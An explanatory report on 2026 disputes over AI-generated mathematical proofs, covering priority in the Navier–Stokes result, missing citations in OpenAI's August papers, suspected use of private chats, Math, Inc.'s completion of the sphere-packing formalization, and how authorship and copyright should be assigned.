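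Bubeck gave further reasons for treating Alpöge differently. He says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, so he couldn't regard Alpöge as an independent academic. He had also wanted to offer the pair OpenAI's internal model so they could try to extend their work from Euler to Navier–Stokes, but he didn't know how to handle giving it to a competitor's employee. That is a good reason to be careful about access to the model, but a weaker reason to keep Alpöge off a paper that OpenAI was going to publish anyway. Buckmaster describes the collaboration as purely personal, with no official involvement by either man's employer.

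Alpöge also alleged in his written account that he had heard a loud conversation in the hallway, including an offer of a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. eChai Ventures notes that nobody else had confirmed this. Altman says OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first, to suggest that they get the prize, and to make Buckmaster the lead author on a rewrite. He wrote that Bubeck and everyone else on the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". Alpöge said he would have been happy to collaborate and didn't care whether he was an author on that step.

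The talks ended badly, and Buckmaster and Bubeck disagree about what Bubeck meant by a remark about Buckmaster's career. Buckmaster said that he would go public if OpenAI released its result in the way it had proposed. He says Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?", and that he took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was facing "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and had asked why anyone would risk a career over them. He has apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words" and says he withdrew the remark immediately.

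They also disagree about how much people contributed to the proof. Buckmaster says he learned on the calls that a whole team had worked on it, and that someone had used Codex to write the prompt OpenAI showed him. OpenAI's post describes staff directing the search. Bubeck's statement that the team supplied no meaningful mathematics could still be true, but "very little human input" is a misleading summary of what people did. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's paper lists the company as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

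### Priority and the prize

OpenAI concedes priority to Buckmaster and Alpöge for the Euler equations with an outside force. Quanta Magazine reports that it claims priority for Navier–Stokes. The concession doesn't cover the Euler equations without a force, which OpenAI's agents had also solved. Within three hours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's release, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and two colleagues announced a singularity for the unforced Euler equations, starting from an approximate flow that a neural network had found. But Terence Tao noted that they had not yet rigorously demonstrated its stability, and that doing so might take enormous further effort.

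Buckmaster did not claim the Navier–Stokes result of September for himself. He wrote that if OpenAI's model had closed the gap, that was "a remarkable thing" and the company should say so loudly, "with the history intact". He credits the basic idea of his own project to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and he thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," but he was very happy for Buckmaster.

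OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. It can't award the prize to anyone else, so at most it could have offered Buckmaster its support. The decision belongs to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, says the problem has "apparently been settled". It refers to the institute's rules for evaluating solutions and assigning credit, and calls the process "deliberately unhurried".

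Under those rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it, according to Popular AI. The institute therefore can't award a prize for OpenAI's proof before September 2028. By then it will probably also have to consider Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof, which also settles the official problem.

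## When does an AI proof use other people's work without proper credit?

Five weeks before the Navier–Stokes dispute began, mathematicians accused OpenAI of failing to credit other people's work. Complaints like this come in three kinds. A proof may use published work without citing it properly, which anyone can check by reading the papers. A model may have learned from unpublished work, such as ideas that researchers typed into a chatbot. If the chat was private, usually only the company can find out whether its model learned from it. Or a company may finish a project that other people are publicly working on. In these cases the facts tend to be clear, and people argue about whether the company behaved well.

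### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced results that an internal version of its model Astra had found on ten problems. Staff used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal spheres can fill space in high dimensions |
| Error-correcting codes | Lower ceilings on how many codewords can stay a given distance apart |
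| Non-sofic groups | They exist |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: an algebra built from a certain kind of group doesn't always determine the group |
| Arithmetic circuits | Higher minimum numbers of steps for computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Even approximate answers to this question about grids of points are hard to compute |
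| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | Much larger networks whose links one can colour without a single-coloured triangle |
| Extremal graph theory | Two conjectures about how many links a network can have without containing certain patterns are false |

According to the announcement, these problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists immediately objected to that description of the problem about non-sofic groups.

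### What a sofic group is

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The most concrete examples consist of permutations, which are ways of rearranging a finite set of objects. A group is sofic if permutations can imitate every finite part of it as accurately as one likes. More exactly, for any finite list of elements and any small number ε, one can assign permutations of some finite set to the elements so that

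- the permutation for "h, then g" has the same effect as the permutation for h followed by the one for g, except on a fraction ε of the objects,
- the permutation for any element that does something moves all but a fraction ε of the objects.

The second condition rules out assigning every element the permutation that moves nothing.

For example, the integers form a group under addition. Each integer k can stand for turning a circle of 1,000 objects by k places. Turning by 3 places and then 4 is the same as turning by 7, and every integer from −100 to 100 except 0 moves every object. A larger circle works the same way for larger integers, so this group is sofic.

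Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years nobody knew of one that wasn't. Proving that a group isn't sofic is hard because it means ruling out imitations by permutations of every finite set, however large.

### Where the proof's ideas came from

OpenAI's proof relies on two earlier theorems, which the Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest summarised on 4 August. Gábor Kun, who works there, proved one of them in 2016. It concerns groups with property (T), a strong form of rigidity. Permutations that imitate such a group form a network that links each object to the places where the permutations send it. Kun showed that, after a negligible change, this network splits into expanders, networks with no large part that is nearly cut off from the rest.

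Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology proved the other in 2019. Suppose a single expander carries an imitation of a group K, together with a second group J whose operations commute with those of K. Then every finite part of J must look exactly like part of a finite group. Thompson's group V, an infinite group, doesn't have this property, so it can't be J.

One could therefore look for a non-sofic group among groups that contain a suitable K alongside a copy of V. However, Kun's theorem gives many expanders, while the later theorem needs a single one. If there are two identical expanders, for instance, swapping them commutes with everything that happens inside each, but it moves the points of each expander into the other.

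OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a model-written account of the ten proofs, describes how the model got from many expanders to one. The group contains elements that squeeze a subgroup into a smaller copy of itself. When these elements move an object, it almost never lands in a much smaller expander than the one it came from. The model converted the sizes of the expanders into scores between 0 and 1. A permutation only rearranges the objects, so the total score can't change. Scores almost never fall noticeably, so they can't often rise noticeably either. The expanders that matter are therefore nearly equal in size and can be matched with each other. One of them then carries both K and V, which contradicts Kun and Thom's theorem.

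The model built its group from the binary Leavitt algebra, whose elements act on infinite strings of 0s and 1s by adding and removing digits at the front. Two mathematicians had independently connected such algebras with Thompson's groups in 2004.

In *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026), Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, tested which part of the proof was new by building a non-sofic group without the Leavitt algebra. His construction, posted on the evening of OpenAI's announcement, still needed OpenAI's criterion for showing that a group isn't sofic, so he concluded that the criterion was the key novelty. He thinks experts who knew Kun and Thom's work could probably have proved it but might not have thought to state it. There are countless possible strengthenings of the 2019 theorem, many of them false or useless, and a model can try a lot of them.

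The manuscript did credit its main sources. The Rényi Institute reports that it explicitly names Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as the two principal inputs to this part of the proof. The problem was the wording of the announcement, which most readers would have taken to mean that mathematicians were stuck, even though the proof depends on a theorem from 2019 that was clearly progress. One could defend the wording because nobody had settled the main question. OpenAI withdrew the claim on 3 August.

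### The charge of misconduct

The accusation of misconduct concerned a different result, about sphere packing. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* quotes only one person using the word "misconduct", Steven Miller of Yeshiva University. Miller says the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI presented as its own. He called the company's conduct deliberate and "completely systematic".

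Fournier-Facio was milder about the soficity paper. He told the magazine that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly, and he blamed a "big PR machine" for the exaggeration. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make "small updates" that week. Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* dates the revised paper to 6 August.

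Human mathematicians often miss citations too. Fournier-Facio thanks two colleagues for pointing out citations missing from his note. He calls such comments an essential part of mathematics, and says they are possible only when a paper names an author and gives an email address. In a footnote, he points readers to OpenAI's paper for comparison.

US federal rules on research misconduct define plagiarism as using someone's ideas, results or words without appropriate credit, but count it as misconduct only if it was done intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The soficity paper named its sources, so it isn't misconduct by that standard. The announcement was misleading, as press releases about human research sometimes are. If Miller is right about the sphere-packing paper, a human author would at least have owed him a correction. Calling the omission misconduct would require evidence about what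 OpenAI's staff knew or failed to check, and Scientific American's article contains none.

A company that publishes ten model-written papers at once has less excuse than a person who forgets one reference, because it should expect models to leave out sources. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the papers' correctness. The Association for Computing Machinery's rules, quoted in siliconreckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, go further and require every author to take responsibility for "all content", which includes the citations.

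### Why models leave out sources

Training adjusts the same parameters on vast numbers of texts, and the finished model contains no record of which idea came from which paper. The model can therefore use an argument from a paper without being able to identify the source. It also generates citations like any other text, by predicting likely tokens, so a correct lemma can come with a wrong citation or none.

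When an agent looks up a theorem while searching for a proof, the harness can record every query it makes and every file it opens. That record doesn't include what the model learned in training.

This gap in the record matters less for published work, because mathematicians are expected to cite an earlier proof of the same idea even if they found the idea independently. A reader who finds the earlier paper has therefore shown that a citation is missing, whether or not the model learned from it. With a private chat, whether credit is owed depends on whether the model learned from the chat, and a resemblance can only suggest that it did.

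### Checks before release

Agents can search for earlier work before a proof comes out. In Claude's August search on the zeta function, referee agents found that one calculation matched a published theorem that the draft hadn't credited. But many automatic citation checks, including the one in QED, only compare the cited theorems with their sources, so they can't detect missing citations.

Experts are better placed to notice such gaps if they have enough time. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, their companion paper to OpenAI's May result, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to three groups of earlier authors. They do so "at least in retrospect", crediting those authors without claiming that the model took the ideas from their papers.

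The August results had much less outside review. Fournier-Facio saw an early version of the soficity paper on 31 July, one day before the release, and went through it with two colleagues. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker theorem on quantum parallel repetition in 2016, received the manuscript on that problem a couple of days before its release but was too busy to read it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) was pleased that the proof starts where his paper left off. He thought its further techniques were "probably known, in some collective fashion," to specialists in two other fields. Although he is an expert on the problem, he couldn't immediately say who else deserved credit, and he asked those specialists to come forward.

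Yuen also complained that the manuscript explains routine steps at length and introduces its main new idea deep in the paper without comment. This makes the credit harder to check, because a reader has to find the new idea before looking for the earlier work it draws on.

### Thom's conversations with ChatGPT

Thom had a more serious worry than citations. For months, he and a colleague in Dresden had used ChatGPT to discuss extensions of his joint work with Kun, including what he calls the expander matching problem. Some accounts, including Torres (2026) in *No. 025*, attribute these discussions to Thom and Kun, but Thom mentions only a Dresden colleague in his email, and Kun works in Budapest.

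Shortly after the announcement, Thom emailed Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI to ask whether his conversations with ChatGPT had been in the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Sellke's answer: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

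Thom published the exchange in September, after OpenAI had said in the Navier–Stokes dispute that it couldn't rule out that de-identified user data had helped its models. He called Sellke's answer "plainly dishonest", arguing that it could only have been about access during the search and that it left out the same caveat about training. He did not claim proof that the model had used his chats, and he asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. OpenAI had not publicly responded by 10 September, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026).

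OpenAI could have trained on the chats. On 29 June, Thom turned off the setting that allows training, but that doesn't affect earlier conversations. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Nothing in the report connects this practice to Thom.

The best evidence for Thom's suspicion is that he had discussed a problem called "matching expanders" in the chats, and matching expanders is the main new step in OpenAI's proof. But anyone who tried to combine the published theorems would also run into this problem, because they would have to get from many expanders to one.

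Thom was also surprised that the model took his route, since he considered approaches based on quantum games more promising. OpenAI's account of the search partly explains this. It lists a failed early attempt with linear-system groups, which come from the study of quantum games, so the model apparently tried that approach too. The account is limited evidence, because a model wrote it afterwards and OpenAI published it. It also can't show whether a chat had made the model more likely to take the successful route.

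Other models may also have proved that non-sofic groups exist. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable both did so in their chat interfaces. Fable's success would be more informative, because Anthropic has no access to ChatGPT's logs. But both reported proofs came after the announcement, when people already knew which answer to look for and could read a proof.

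A strong model could have found the proof from the published papers without a leak, so Thom's suspicion is unproven. Sellke's denial is also hard to assess, because it doesn't mention any check of Thom's account or of the training data. As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, it would help to check whether the private material and the proof share ideas that no published paper contains.

If a human colleague had discussed the problem with Thom for months and then published this proof without mentioning him, most mathematicians would consider that a serious breach, even if his ideas had helped only a little. A model can learn from a conversation without anyone at the company knowing, so OpenAI's staff could have failed to credit Thom without meaning to deceive anyone. But they would still be responsible for a confident denial if they hadn't checked. Whether OpenAI's terms allowed it to use the chats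 is a separate question.

In *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (October 2026), Thom and Sandhu credit OpenAI with the first proof of the theorem. Weisstein reports that their own construction began as an AI-generated argument that Thom reworked.

### Gauss and the sphere-packing project

Both sides largely agree on how Math, Inc. came to finish a formalization of sphere packing that other people had started. Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on an exchange in Lausanne, began the project with Maryna Viazovska in early 2024. Viazovska wrote the first version of a blueprint, a plan that breaks the proof into steps small enough to formalize. The project went public in June 2025, and volunteers could reserve tasks so that two people wouldn't do the same work.

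According to the Sphere Packing Project's account, Math, Inc. contacted the team in autumn 2025. The company's agent, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps in the Lean code, including a version of an integral that the team had struggled with for months. The company contributed some of these results and then stopped communicating. In December, Hariharan and Viazovska publicly invited AI companies to take part.

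On the night of 29 January 2026, Math, Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee. The next morning, Han asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing eight dimensions first, and Han told him that Gauss had already done so, so the team learned of the work only after it was done.

Math, Inc.'s explanations differ slightly. Auguste Poiroux, a co-founder, said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that his small team had concentrated on improving Gauss, used the eight-dimensional proof as a test, and was surprised by the complete result. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says the company had set out to complete the rest of the project. Under either explanation, the company knew whose project it was. Poiroux admitted that "we didn't fully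 consider the consequences" and promised to be more careful.

Gauss started with the human team's blueprint, definitions, formal statement of the theorem and about 20,000 lines of Lean. It brought the total to 80,000 lines, and a later clean-up cut that to 60,000. Its most important contribution was a proof that the Fourier transform leaves two functions unchanged up to a sign. This requires moving an integration path that touches a line where the functions aren't defined, a step the team hadn't yet managed to formalize. But Gauss also repeated itself, proved facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 separately, and reproved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues report that getting the proof was easier than cleaning up the code.

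The team had estimated that the eight-dimensional case would take six more months. Hariharan and another leading member, Seewoo Lee, were students, and those months would have given them and the volunteers more results to their names. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, describes the fear that Math, Inc. would advertise the result as a success for AI alone. His bigger worry was that the company would declare the project finished. The participants wanted a better understanding of Viazovska's theorem, which nobody had doubted, and a library that others could use. People would have little incentive to do that work once someone else had taken the credit. Avigad uses a colleague's term, "drive-by proving", for what Math, Inc. did.

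Mathematicians have no rule that reserves a public project for the people who started it, and this team had openly asked for help from AI. But if a human had joined the project, stopped communicating and finished it in private, they would have ignored the system for reserving tasks and let students spend months on steps that were already done. Most colleagues would call that inconsiderate. Publishing the result without crediting the blueprint and the earlier code would have been plagiarism.

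Math, Inc. avoided that. The team checked Gauss's code, and the two sides agreed on a joint announcement. The company's post names the human contributors and describes their blueprint and code. The preprint has seven authors, with Hariharan first and the others in alphabetical order. Poiroux is the only one from Math, Inc. Gauss is not an author, but the abstract credits it with the final stages, and the text says it "directly used the human-written Lean code and blueprint". In April the authors were still investigating how closely Gauss's proof follows the blueprint, and they expected that new proofs might replace parts of it.

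## Who should be named as the author of an AI-generated proof?

Readers normally assume that the people named on a mathematics paper came up with its ideas, are responsible for its mistakes and can list it on a job application, but there have always been exceptions. *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes two professors who prove a theorem, ask their student to write it up, and leave their own names off the paper to help the student's career.

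When a model finds a proof, nobody both came up with the ideas and can answer for them. The model has no career and loses nothing if the proof is wrong, and the people who can answer for the proof only checked it. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Lance Fortnow imagines that you write a paper by email with a student who seems to be doing half the work, and then discover that the student has mostly been feeding your emails to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. The student shouldn't be an author, but Fortnow thinks it would feel strange to publish the paper as yours alone.

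### Six arrangements

Mathematicians and companies have assigned authorship in different ways. OpenAI named only itself as the author of its unit distance paper in May 2026, and Liu notes that it did the same for its 722 manuscripts in October. Anthropic's August paper on the zeros of the zeta function names Claude. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song put their own names on *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) but credited the main ideas to AI, in words from Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

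Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a short note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Two other papers describe AI's part in more detail: *Tight Bounds for (1+ε)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Trees in Doubling Metrics* (2026) and one by Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich.

| Work | Named author | Wording on who did what | Who answers for errors |
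|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | OpenAI | "OpenAI", with no people on the author line | The company |
| Zeros of the zeta function | Claude | "The argument and its verification are the author's" | Two employees "take responsibility for its communication" |
| Minimum spanning trees | Khanna, Putterman and Song | Main ideas "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention" | The three authors |
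| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, for the note | "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" | Alpöge |
| Approximate spanning trees | The human authors | ChatGPT "materially affected" one analysis and two proofs | The human authors |
| Schmitt's paper | Schmitt | A label on each passage, human or AI | Schmitt |

### Credit for the ideas

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If cables between three towns cost 1, 2 and 3, the cheapest network uses the first two and costs 3. The algorithm that Khanna, Putterman and Song posted on 23 November finds such a tree in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to do this using random choices, but for decades nobody could do it without them. The three wrote that the main ideas came from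 the model 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

That statement prevents a misunderstanding only among people who open the paper. They can learn from it where the ideas came from and whom to ask about the proof. But most researchers will see the result as a citation to three names, and a hiring committee may see only a line on a CV.

The paper on approximate spanning trees concerns trees whose total weight is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. Its authors explain that ChatGPT helped remove extra factors of log(1/ε) from the running time in one theorem and helped develop the proofs of two others. Each such factor is about 10 for a tree within 0.1% of the minimum weight, using base-2 logarithms. Readers can therefore tell which theorems ChatGPT contributed to, but not how much it contributed.

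Schmitt's labels are even finer. However, a label on a passage shows who wrote the words, not necessarily who had the idea, because a person and a model can write up each other's arguments.

It can also be hard to say who came up with an idea. Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right full-scale setting for them. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

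His main example starts from Sergei Stepanov's method for bounding the number of solutions to certain equations. One constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with each zero having multiplicity m, which means that it counts m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros counted this way, so there are at most D/m solutions. If D is 1,000 and m is 10, there are at most 100 solutions.

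You can check multiplicity in a polynomial by differentiating it, but whole numbers have no derivative. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would have a chain of 1,000 links. Alpöge expected the proposal to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

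The plan was Alpöge's. He describes the chain as something he and Claude came to together, and Claude suggested its startling length. A model from OpenAI, a rival company, may also deserve some credit. According to Mowshowitz, the note's timeline begins with a result about "Stepanov determinants" that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the generalized Riemann hypothesis on 16 November.

Commentators have divided the credit in their headlines to suit their own views. Mowshowitz puts Claude first. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein names both Alpöge and Claude in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician.

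Alpöge's account supports what Marcus says about the guidance, but it can't show that Claude would have failed without that guidance. The closest thing to a test is the August search on the zeta function, in which Claude had only a non-mathematician's encouragement and did not prove the hypothesis. But that search took place three months earlier, before OpenAI's October result, and possibly used a weaker model.

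### Responsibility for errors

According to Anthropic, Claude volunteered to write up the August result. The paper divides responsibility in an unusual way. Its first page credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Ralph Furman and Alpöge, who checked the argument independently, are responsible for how the paper communicates the result. But Claude writes in the acknowledgments that "any errors that remain are the author's".

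Human authors use that phrase to protect colleagues who helped them, accepting the blame themselves when they have a reputation to lose. When the author is a model, the phrase puts the blame on something that can't suffer from it. The theorems have a Lean proof, so a mathematical error is unlikely, but Lean doesn't check citations or explanations.

The acknowledgments also call Sumner "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author". That is generous, since he supplied none of the mathematics, and it makes his absence from the author line odd.

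OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, because a company can correct its papers, withdraw them and be embarrassed. OpenAI did all three after its October release. But a reader with a question about a lemma needs a person to write to, not just a company's name.

Lean reduces the need for someone to vouch for a proof's correctness. Mathematicians could be confident that Alpöge's proof was right even though he had not mastered large parts of it when he released it. But they could not expect him to explain every step or to know whose earlier ideas the code used.

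### What the rules require

Fortnow reports that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on research conduct. COPE says AI tools can't be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It adds that tools aren't legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

These reasons exclude Claude as an author, but they don't obviously exclude OpenAI. A company is a legal entity that can sign a licence and declare its large financial interest in the result.

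The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher in computer science, excludes both. siliconreckoner quotes its criteria, under which an author must

- be an identifiable human being,
- have made substantial intellectual contributions to some part of the work, and have helped to draft or revise it,
- take full responsibility for everything in it.

The ACM also doesn't allow a group to be listed as an author. In January 2023, the preprint server arXiv told authors not to list AI language tools as authors, and the journal *Nature* announced the same policy.

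Khanna, Putterman and Song can meet the ACM's criteria if verifying and simplifying the algorithm counts as a substantial contribution, as it arguably should. Sumner would not meet them, because he couldn't take responsibility for the mathematics. The zeta paper's best candidates for human authorship would be Furman and Alpöge, who studied the argument closely but didn't find it.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026, is mathematicians' own statement on the matter. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. About 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of 16, including Schmitt, spent the next eight months on the text. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Gizmodo that they published it only after reaching "full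 consensus". The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, though its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The declaration's website lists 2,616 signatories.

The declaration asks mathematicians to do the following:

- Disclose their use of AI and other software in a separate section of each paper.
- Accept that responsibility for correctness and citations rests "exclusively with the human authors".
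- Keep credit, as well as responsibility, with humans.
- Search actively for the sources of a result, and say so in the paper if they can't attribute it properly.

The declaration isn't binding, but it calls on professional organizations to write authorship rules that are. It says credit should stay with humans because AI may obscure "the collective human labor behind a result" but doesn't replace it. This is a good reason to cite the mathematicians whose work a model draws on, but a weaker reason to name a particular person as the author of an argument that person didn't find.

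### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI made roughly this point when it released its ten results on 1 August. It argued that when a system has produced a whole proof, naming people as authors misrepresents what the system did and what human intellectual work is. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs and took responsibility for correctness, but the model produced the arguments.

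The zeta paper shows why this objection has some merit. If Anthropic had followed the declaration and named only Furman and Alpöge, readers who saw only the author line would have concluded that these two had found the proof. That would have been false, and unfair to mathematicians who do find such proofs.

But people can be named as authors without making a false claim. The ACM requires each author to contribute to some part of the work, not necessarily the main idea, and the paper can say where that idea came from. Khanna, Putterman and Song did this, so their paper follows the rules without misrepresenting anyone. OpenAI's argument is a good one against naming people without explaining what they did, but it doesn't rule out naming people who explain their part.

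Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member of the Leiden working group, criticized OpenAI's statement on the blog siliconreckoner. He pointed out that OpenAI professed "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's impact on mathematics, including the declaration's signers, then contradicted the declaration in the next sentence. He also ran the statement through Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text, which classified the contradicting sentence as AI-generated. Harris says he has no opinion on how reliable Pangram is.

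Neither point is a strong argument against OpenAI's position. As one of Harris's readers replied, a person can respect someone and still disagree with them. A sentence about authorship can be true or false no matter who wrote it.

Harris's more useful claim is that the declaration's position on authorship is political and doesn't follow from a universal idea of what an author is. If he is right, neither side can settle the question by defining "author", and the declaration's supporters have to show that their convention works better than the alternative. The best argument for it, from another of Harris's readers, is that whoever takes the credit for a publication should also take the blame, which gives people a reason to check their work before they put their names on it.

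OpenAI separates responsibility from credit. Another member of the working group told Harris that it was "extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. The employees do give up credit, but the company still gets it, because people cite its name and news about the proof advertises its model.

A company can get credit for a proof even without an author line. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that computing the permanent of a large table of numbers takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson calls the stronger of the two bounds "Anthropic's result".

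A company therefore has a commercial reason to understate what people contributed. *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* describes a scenario in which a firm hires three mathematicians to solve a problem, then attributes their proof to its AI to attract investors. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but an investor can't tell whether it did from seeing "OpenAI" on an author line. They would learn much more from an account of the prompts, the failed attempts and the human corrections.

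Human authors have the opposite incentive, since a CV looks better if the model's part seems small. If hiring committees treat AI-generated ideas as the named authors' achievement, researchers with access to the strongest models will have an advantage. The declaration raises a related worry about people who lack access to these tools or refuse to use them.

One of Harris's readers proposed a compromise in which people could list an AI as a co-author, but the human authors would take all the responsibility. The spanning tree paper would then list the model alongside Khanna, Putterman and Song, so anyone who saw only the citation would know that AI had played a large part. The ACM would reject this arrangement under its current rules. It would also put a product's name in every citation, and readers couldn't tell from the name alone whether the model had found the whole proof or fixed a lemma.

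### Naming everyone who built the model

Sébastien Bubeck gave a different reason for OpenAI's author line. After another writer on Fortnow's blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the unit distance proof, Bubeck told Fortnow that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

Fortnow agreed, but concluded that if everyone contributed, the paper should name everyone, which OpenAI had not done. Physicists already do this. The ATLAS Collaboration's paper on the Higgs boson has only the collaboration's name at the top but lists nearly 3,000 authors at the end. Fortnow thinks OpenAI should do the same if it publishes in a journal, and should choose at least one corresponding author to deal with legal matters. He would not add the mathematicians whose work was in the training data, because researchers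 cite the people they rely on and don't make them co-authors.

Listing individual staff would solve some of the problems with naming only "OpenAI" as the author. Staff would get credit they could take to another employer, and readers would have someone to contact. But such a list fits the ACM's rules badly, because an engineer who made the training run more reliable can't take full responsibility for an argument about number fields, and may never have heard of the mathematical problem.

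The comparison with physics is also imperfect. The people who built the ATLAS detector built it to look for particles such as the Higgs boson. OpenAI's staff built a general-purpose model, so their connection to any one theorem is much looser. In that respect they are closer to the developers of a computer algebra system, whom mathematicians cite but don't name as co-authors.

Fortnow accepts this comparison once a model is public. If an outsider solves an open problem with a released model, even with a single prompt, he thinks the model has become a tool and its developers no longer need to be authors. That fits the spanning tree paper. But Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude, so Fortnow's approach would make everyone at Anthropic who worked on it an author. The release date is a convenient criterion, but it has little to do with who produced the proof. If Anthropic had released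 the same model a day earlier, none of its developers would qualify as authors, although their contributions would have been the same.

Fortnow also imagines an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes one. He would name the person who built it as the author. He leaves open what to do if someone merely tells an ordinary agent to read papers, prove theorems and write up the results. Under the ACM's rules, that person could become an author only by contributing to the work and understanding it well enough to answer for it. If nobody did, the proof would have no eligible author, and the ACM's journals couldn't publish it even if it were correct.

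People can still be named as authors when they explain a proof. Nine mathematicians signed the companion paper to OpenAI's unit distance proof, though none is named on the proof itself. Rubinstein is using Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

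## Who owns a proof, and who may use the conversations behind it?

Nobody can own a theorem, and being named as the author of a proof doesn't make someone its owner. A person can own the text or Lean code of a proof, but in the United States only the parts that a human created. The law gives even less protection to an idea that a mathematician types into a chatbot, so what happens to it depends mostly on the company's terms of service.

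### Copyright covers the wording

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement of 1994 excludes "mathematical concepts", and section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes every idea, principle and discovery. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), when it ruled that the copyright on a book teaching a new method of bookkeeping stopped other people from copying the book but not from using the method.

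Anyone may use the idea behind Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, though copying a modern textbook's account of it could infringe copyright. Someone who explains a colleague's new proof in their own words without naming the colleague commits plagiarism, but usually not copyright infringement.

The same distinction applies to Lean code. A long formal proof involves many choices about which lemmas to use, what to call them and how to order them, while Mathlib's one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis involves hardly any. US courts generally don't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

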